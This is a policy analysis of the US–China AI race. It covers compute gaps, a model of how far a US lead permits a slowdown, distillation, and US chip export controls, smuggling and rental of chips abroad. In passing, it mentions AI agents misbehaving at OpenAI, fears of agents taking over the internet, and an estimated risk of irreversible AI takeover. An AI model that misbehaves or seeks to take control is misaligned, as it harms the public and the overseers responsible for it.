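The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much. Earlier estimates were lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the ratio at about ten, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a ratio of five. The estimates come from different dates, and analysts have to guess how many chips have been smuggled and decide how to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

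The exact ratio matters if Beijing ever puts all of China's compute into one project. The AI Futures Project points out that American compute is spread over many companies, and estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the US has five times as much compute as China, China has at most 17% of the world total, and a single national project could have more than Google. If the US has 16 times as much, China has at most 6%, and a national project would only be level with OpenAI. Pooling everything would also leave no compute for the factories and hospitals that AI Plus is meant to serve.

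The difference in spending is also large. Chan testified that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American spenders would spend $764 billion that year and four Chinese ones about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to one. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, but that comparison omits much of the money the Chinese state provides through its own funds.

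If compute were all that mattered, China would be about 13 months behind instead of six and a half, by the estimate that 80,000 Hours uses. Distillation and efficient engineering probably explain part of the difference. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on each piece of text. Chinese developers also store the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory but slightly reduces quality. According to The Decoder, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, concluded from Kimi K3 that a small laboratory with good judgement can build a frontier model with less compute, "even if it can't afford to serve one".

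If the pattern of recent years holds, a Chinese company will match the first American AGI within about half a year, whether or not Beijing has made AGI a goal. But China could run far fewer copies of its own system. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees" whose number depends on compute, so with one-sixteenth of the compute, China would have roughly one-sixteenth of the workers. Recursive self-improvement could then widen the American lead, so the half-year gap may not hold at the point both sides care about most.

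### Can electricity and data carry China ahead?

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research centre GovAI, thinks that neither China's electricity nor its data would matter much during an American slowdown. People who expect China to overtake the United States often point to both, and Qian examined their arguments in December 2026.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian objects that China generates less per person and that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. These objections are weak because a data centre needs only enough spare power nearby. Chan, who regards electricity as a Chinese advantage, told Congress that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind. Even if this new capacity averaged only a fifth of its maximum output, it would supply about twice as much power as all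 American data centres are likely to need in 2030.

Qian's main argument is much stronger. Power is useless for AI without chips and fast memory, and China is short of both. Cheap electricity does help China use less efficient chips, for example by linking many Huawei chips into one large system. But a country that already has more power than its chips can use gains little from adding more power.

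Electricity shortages could still reduce the American lead by leaving companies with chips they can't power. Fedasiuk expects Chinese companies to keep copying American models within months. He therefore argues in Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* that the contest will be decided by who can run AI for the rest of the world, which depends partly on how fast a country builds data centres and how much spare power its grid has. This is a reasonable worry about the next five or ten years, but not a reason to think that China would pull ahead during a slowdown of a few months.

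Qian disputes the claim that China has more training data because of its surveillance system and huge online population. Qian argues that developers everywhere begin by training on much the same public internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese. Popular Chinese platforms such as WeChat don't give outside developers access to their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share with each other.

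Raw text also matters less than it did. Developers now get more of their gains from post-training, when a model learns from specialised examples and practice tasks. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for post-training data is at a very early stage, and its laboratories still buy some of it.

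Robots may be an exception. Chan describes laboratories that Chinese local governments helped set up, where human operators produce training data for robots. One Chinese company says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. This kind of data will do little for a model that writes software or looks for security flaws. It would be far more valuable if AGI needs experience of the physical world, a possibility that some of the institutes studied by Hannas and colleagues are exploring.

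## How much a lead over China would allow a slowdown

People draw opposite conclusions from a lead of about half a year. David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", has said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei sees the lead as time for safety work. In September he wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China, in a passage that Qian quotes. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants restrictions that keep the lead as large as possible, so that democracies can slow down without falling behind.

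### A simple model of the lead

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how this budget works. It measures progress in months, so a country at its usual pace makes one month of progress each month. Suppose the United States leads by L months and slows to a fraction p of its usual pace, while China continues at full pace. China then gains 1 − p months on the United States every month, and the gap closes after

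L / (1 − p) months.

American AI also falls 1 − p months further behind its old schedule every month, so the total delay is exactly L when the gap closes.

If the United States has a lead of 6.5 months and works at half its usual pace, China catches up after 13 months, and American progress is delayed by 6.5 months. A complete halt would use up the lead in 6.5 months and produce the same delay, so a gentler slowdown lasts longer without increasing the total delay. Amodei's claim is therefore correct under these assumptions.

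The lead lasts longer if China slows down too, for instance because it learns from American models and has fewer new ones to learn from. If China's pace falls to a fraction q of what it was, the gap closes after L / (q − p) months, or never if q is no greater than p.

| US pace (p) | China's pace (q) | Months until the gap closes | Total delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 6.5 |
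| 0.5 | 0.75 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | never | no limit |

When the United States is at half speed, a drop in China's pace, q, from 1 to 0.75 doubles the delay that the same lead allows. Much of the disagreement about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead is about the value of q.

### Would China slow down as well?

A December article in ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save effort. Chinese companies can do this through distillation, by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less, or by copying methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a similar comparison with a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

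Several estimates suggest that China would be about twice as far behind without this help. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which made the 13-month estimate based on compute, estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

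The model gives much the same result if half of China's pace depends on America's. China then moves at three-quarters speed when the United States moves at half speed, and the total delay is 13 months however sharply the United States slows. But the agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, because there is little data on how much distillation helps and the analysts may be relying on the same few experiments.

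China might also keep up its speed for longer than the model assumes. A laboratory six months behind still has six months of American work to copy, and it would lose that help only as it caught up. An American slowdown might therefore make it harder for China to overtake the United States but not do much to delay it from catching up. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to see distillation this way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he told staff copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass the original. The difference between catching up and overtaking matters for policy because some people fear a China that is level with the United States, while others fear only one that is well ahead.

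### What each restriction would change

Restrictions could change China's pace, the size of the lead, or how secure the lead is:

- Controls on chips and rented computing would lower q, because Chinese laboratories could run fewer experiments.
- Controls on chipmaking machines would also lower q, but mostly in later years, by limiting how many chips China could make for itself.
- Measures against distillation would lower q by making American progress harder to copy.
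- Limits on researchers and joint research would lower q if they slowed the spread of useful ideas.
- Better protection of model weights would stop a thief from wiping out L all at once.

Anything that lowers China's relative speed, q, while the United States is still at full speed also increases the American lead, L. If China moved at 0.75 of full American speed for a year before an American slowdown began, the lead would grow by three months.

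No restriction will entirely stop laboratories that are behind from benefiting from the leader's progress. Epoch AI notes that once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put more effort into repeating it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information.

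IFP estimates that America's lead is about eight months and that restrictions could extend it to more than two years in the best case. Tighter controls on chips and machines might raise America's compute advantage from about 10 times to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven more months, according to an estimate from the American AI industry, which would benefit from such measures.

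Stopping distillation would give the United States a larger lead, but each month of that lead would allow less delay than the drafting estimates suggest. If Chinese companies could no longer copy American models, their pace would depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

Timing is a bigger problem. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects his proposed restrictions to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but fears that AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Controls on chipmaking machines can hardly add much to the lead in that time.

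Limits on rented chips and distillation can work faster. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that such measures could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If China kept working at full pace, a nine-month lead would allow 2.5 more months of delay than a 6.5-month lead.

### Where the model is too simple

The lead is hard to measure. Researchers usually date models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best ones private for months, so ChinaTalk's article adds about two months to the usual estimate. scaling01 also distinguishes how long ago American models reached China's present level from how long China will need to reach America's. Published figures normally give the first, but a government planning a slowdown needs the second, which is a forecast.

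The share of compute that a company may use for research is also different from p. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gave up half its compute would probably slow down by much less than half.

The model also assumes the two countries have the same full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times as much as China's. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. China without American help would then move at about 0.53 of America's full pace, and the United States could slow to half speed and lose its lead only very slowly. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows exactly how much extra chips speed up research,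 and China could narrow the gap by pooling its compute.

Recursive self-improvement is a more serious omission. Once AI does most AI research, a month of progress may increase capability much more than it does today. A country that used up its lead by slowing down early could have none left at the most dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and the models are good enough to help with safety research. Its team disagrees about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but agrees that it should start around when AI can fully automate software engineering.

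However, the United States could speed up again if China came too close. This makes a slowdown less risky than the model implies, provided that the US government notices in time. Large training runs take months, and a Chinese laboratory might hide its best AI system, so a sensible government would end the slowdown well before its lead ran out.

### How large a lead is enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Several had said that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing AI development. Judging by the policies on offer, Qian thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", a goal that would always let a government find a reason to put off slowing down.

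Anthropic comes closest to giving a figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it does not promise that anyone will slow down once the lead is that large.

The model can be used to calculate the lead needed for a given delay. Suppose the United States wants to delay for 12 months, the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and still be three months ahead at the end. If China stayed at full pace, the United States would need a lead of 15 months, more than double the 6.5 months in the examples above. If half of China's pace depended on America's, a lead of nine months would be enough, which is close to the present lead if that includes two months of unreleased progress.

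Qian, however, thinks psychology is a bigger obstacle than the size of the lead. Many people lump the race for the best model together with competition over electricity, talent, open-weight models and the use of AI in industry. A longer lead on benchmarks will not reassure someone who mainly fears Chinese factories. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

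Congress could guard against this by writing the condition into law in advance, for example by requiring limits on pace to begin once an agreed measure showed a nine-month lead. Companies and officials would argue about the measure, especially since current estimates are uncertain. Even so, the government would be easier to hold to account with a disputed number than without one.

### Would companies spend the time on safety?

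A longer lead would allow a slowdown, but companies could instead use it to build more powerful models. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible if the lead grows because China slows, but they conflict if American companies try to extend it through faster recursive self-improvement, which Qian lists among the usual ideas for widening the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race.

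One proposal from the AI Futures Project would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish nearly all the results and code from its safety research. An auditor would then not have to judge whether each project was truly about safety, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.

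Chinese laboratories are among the competitors who would see what companies publish, so publication would shrink the lead. Auditors could let companies withhold the most sensitive details, but companies could also use any exception to hide ordinary research.

Even a well-used slowdown would leave a lot of risk. In an example based on deliberately rough guesses, the AI Futures Project supposes that rushing to AI that outperforms top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful pacing, with the United States still ahead of China, would cut this to about 40%. The remaining risk helps to explain why the group would prefer an agreement with China, which could provide years of extra time.

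A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute raises a different doubt by modeling a race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. According to The New Indian Express, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect. Restrictions can still gain time by slowing the sprint, but when that time runs out, China will have as much reason to sprint as before.

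### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that a country must give up safeguards to stay ahead. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each government loosens its rules for fear of the others, and all end up less safe. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

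According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead it produces lasts, deregulation speeds up innovation, and going faster makes the country safer overall. Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a weak measure of capability, and the lead in months has been more durable. Epoch AI found that it has not fallen below four months since 2023. Abiri's argument is stronger for particular abilities, which do spread quickly. IFP, for instance, expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026.

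Abiri's case against the second assumption relies partly on environmental rules, which pushed carmakers to innovate. The comparison may be fair for audits or clear liability rules, but it is much less convincing for pacing, which is meant to slow capability growth. Parrack has better evidence that even pacing might lose little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks.

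The third assumption is doubtful because weak safeguards also help a country's enemies. They make it easier for hostile states to use American models for hacking or propaganda, and for small groups to get help with biological weapons.

Supporters of racing can argue that strict American rules would not make China adopt similar ones, which is a reason to be careful about a long halt by one country but hardly applies to most safeguards. A 30-day review before release would delay a model by at most a month, and it would not reduce the lead at all if the company continued its research during the review.

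### Does any slowdown help China?

Trump objects that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, or making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both.

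Trump is right that every month of delay takes a month off the lead if China stays at full pace, but this does not show that the United States would be better off at full speed. American companies cannot yet protect their model weights from a determined state, so if they rush to build a far more powerful model, China may steal it almost at once. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

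Leavy is partly right about open-weight models. Amodei's plan assumes that a developer can withdraw a dangerous model, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But China leads in open-weight models without any American slowdown, mainly because the best American companies keep their weights secret. Limits that applied only to frontier models would not affect smaller American open-weight models.

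Some safeguards might not reduce the lead. ChinaTalk's article considers a rule that would let American companies keep developing models but require another six months of safety tests before release. Chinese laboratories would then wait six months longer for new models to copy, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But the rule would not slow the growth of capabilities, and companies would privately have much stronger models than the public could see.

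Parrack also argues that the United States would keep an important advantage even if China caught up. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This would not reassure someone who thinks one superintelligent system could decide the contest by itself. The argument also depends on the United States keeping its lead in compute, which China could reduce by making, buying or renting more chips.

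## Controls on AI chips and rented computing

The American lead in compute depends largely on rules about which chips Chinese companies can buy or use. The US government has rewritten these rules several times since 2022, often because Nvidia or its customers had found a legal way around the previous version.

### How a chip comes under control

American export law sets limits on performance, and a chip that reaches one of them needs a licence for China. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the bit length, which is how many binary digits each number in the calculation has:

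TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Chips can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length makes ratings at different bit lengths comparable. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) bases the score on the chip's theoretical peak, at whichever bit length gives the highest result.

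A company could get round a limit on TPP by linking many small chips that each fall just below it. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it fits any row of this table:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
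| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt below 4,800.

Nvidia's published specifications give these results for three of its chips:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The A100 exceeds the main limit by 4%, and the H100 has more than three times the performance the limit allows. The H20 is about 1% below the 2,400 limit, and its density is just under the 3.2 limit. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but disabled most of its processing power. The same performance on a piece smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit and required a licence.

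### Why Nvidia could design chips for the limits

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, had a different second test, based on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the two thresholds as a processing score of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections. Slower connections hamper training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but Chinese companies could still build large clusters.

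In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and introduced a limit on performance density. The new rules covered the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*. Nvidia responded by developing the H20 for the Chinese market.

Neither TPP nor density measures how fast a chip can read its memory, so the H20 was more useful than its score suggests. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, can read them at most 48 times a second, while an H20, which reads 4,000, can read them up to 57 times. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* put the H20's advantage over the H100 in running language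 models at over 20%. Tom's Hardware calculated that the H20 could be 6.69 times slower than the H100, the ratio of their TPPs, in work that depends on raw calculation.

Memory speed then became more important because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and much of their later training consists of writing and grading answers. By early 2025 BIS also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, when a supplier sold it separately, but this rule did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese AI company could therefore buy this kind of memory inside an H20 without the licence that a Chinese chipmaker needed to buy it separately.

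### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Its Framework for AI Diffusion put countries in three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to wartime rationing. Close allies had almost free access, and China and other countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in the middle, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national quota of TPP. A company in one of these countries could get more than six times the national quota if BIS certified its security. The rule also covered the weights of some models.

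The quotas would have made smuggling and renting through third countries harder, since any chips that reached China that way would have used up a limited supply. But they also limited how much computing friendly countries could have. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS promised a much simpler replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, but it took a year and a half to arrive.

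The policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, although it was still below the published thresholds. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) reports that BIS had approved only limited quantities by December. A company planning a data centre in China could not have predicted any of this from the text of the rules.

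### The decision to license the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for giving the US government 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but about 40% more memory bandwidth. The month before, Trump had refused to allow the sale of a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), kept the thresholds but changed how officials review applications. Officials had previously presumed denial, but would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so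 the bureau probably set the limits to fit it.

An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China of a given chip cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment.
- The buyer must not be a military user or give one remote access, and the exporter must list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely.

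The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that most of the chips come from Taiwan, and that sending them through an American laboratory also lets the US government collect its 25% share as a tariff. The laboratory can confirm what a chip can do but not who will later use it in China, and BIS has little power to check.

Even with the cap, some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* calculated that a million would raise the AI compute China installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with using only Chinese chips. Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China without exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. *How Much Progress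 Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the new policy could shrink the per-chip performance gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Sullivan, the former Biden adviser, objected that China's main problem in AI was a shortage of computing power and that Trump was solving it. The Brookings commentary defended looser controls on commercial grounds, provided that superintelligence is not imminent.

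White House officials had a more tactical reason. They wanted to keep approved buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and "hooked" on American technology, which would take customers from Huawei. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that they also said sales would be too small to make Chinese companies dangerous competitors. These arguments conflict, because sales that small would probably not hurt Huawei.

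Khan and colleagues make the stronger objection that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply and replace few Chinese ones. That seems right while the shortage lasts. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia chips also write software for Nvidia's system, which could slow China's move to Huawei chips, but Beijing can force that move by other means.

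In 2025 China banned foreign chips from state-funded data centres that were less than 30% complete, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank. It also blocked Nvidia's H200 chips at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Few of the chips arrived at first. BIS approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had sought. In July a Commerce Department official said shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in revenue from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped all shipments, including licensed ones. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

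Critics in Congress complained that over 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military. This is slightly misleading because, judging by the dates in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, only Tencent, with 17% of the total, was formally on the list when BIS approved its purchase. But if military links are a reason to refuse a licence, Tencent's approval is the harder one to explain.

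### Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries

Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. For example, a company in Malaysia or Singapore orders servers, supposedly for its own use, and then sends them to China. Prosecutors allege a scheme like this in the $2.5 billion Super Micro case.

The largest suspected case since then involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and returned 11 days later. The affair made export enforcement a national issue, but it remains unclear how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

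Front companies can also order new chips from a factory. In late 2024, researchers found that Huawei had probably used a company called Sophgo to get nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the Center for a New American Security (2026). Those chips went into Huawei's Ascend 910B processors, so some of China's apparent progress in chipmaking was really TSMC's work. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made this point in opposing the decision to sell H200 chips, which officials had reportedly justified partly by citing Huawei's progress (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

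A Chinese company might also try to buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. Since October 2023, sales anywhere in the world have needed a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action. A subsidiary that hides its owner is harder to stop. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies are looking for computing in America and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China (*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Hindustan Times).

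### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese laboratory can train a model on chips it doesn't own. It can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, pay by the hour and download the finished weights. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia this way. An Indonesian company bought the servers for about $100 million after signing up INF Tech as a customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*.

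ChinaTalk estimated that by November 2026 rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled such chips.

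In the best-known case, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300, one of the best Blackwell chips, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of acquiring its own servers with these chips and of copying an Anthropic model, according to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken American rules, but renting them would not necessarily have done so.

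In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described such rentals as perfectly legal, even in data centres inside the United States. Most companies had assumed the same. The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese customer was "for" that customer. BIS now maintains that it was, and that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with open disbelief, partly because BIS had said in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

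BIS issued the long-promised replacement for that rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot stay under it by spreading work over several sites.

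Most chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer has American headquarters and the exporter reports the shipment. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit must get permission by 17 February 2027.

The rule has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent computing in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as the one that picks the next video on TikTok, but an inspector outside the building can't easily tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a language model. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of this computing, gets 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance.

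ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect and found that, by the end of 2028, it would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly over a month for every 10% of rented compute it stopped. Stopping half would delay that growth by five or six months. The effect on Chinese models would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories can still copy American models. The 2028 estimate is also less relevant to people who expect dangerous AI within a year.

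VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) includes two accounts of possible delays. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was already behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without any foreign computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Neither account proves that the rule will cause delays, and a company already behind schedule has a reason to blame US restrictions.

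### What Congress would add

Two bills would address these ways round the controls. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. As introduced, it would give companies six months to add a way of checking where controlled chips are, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. One possible method of checking is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away.

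Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its software for locating processors. But tracking does not restrict renting, because a chip in Johor can be rented out without leaving its declared location.

The Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap by extending export controls to the use of chips over the internet. The House passed one version in 2024 and another in 2026, but the Senate had not voted on the second as of November. Much of what the bill was meant to do is now in the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against remote access and would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

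Congress was close to passing the Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act on chipmaking machines. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it, but the prospects were good because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed.

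These would be laws, which matters because an administration can stop enforcing a BIS rule at will, as Trump's did with the Diffusion Rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule for the Commerce Department, and ChinaTalk already doubts that the department will enforce it.

### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI research comes from Chinese laboratories. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free chips for training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July and apologised in October for limiting use of K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's shortage is probably real, because the company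 turned away paying customers. But American laboratories also run short of chips, so part of the shortage is due to ordinary growth.

Chinese production is still small. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, fewer than the number of better American chips BIS approved for China in six months. Huawei has put many of its chips in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI. Khan and colleagues expected China to make only 1% to 2% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. They add that this depends on continued controls on chipmaking machines, so the gap can't be attributed to the chip thresholds alone.

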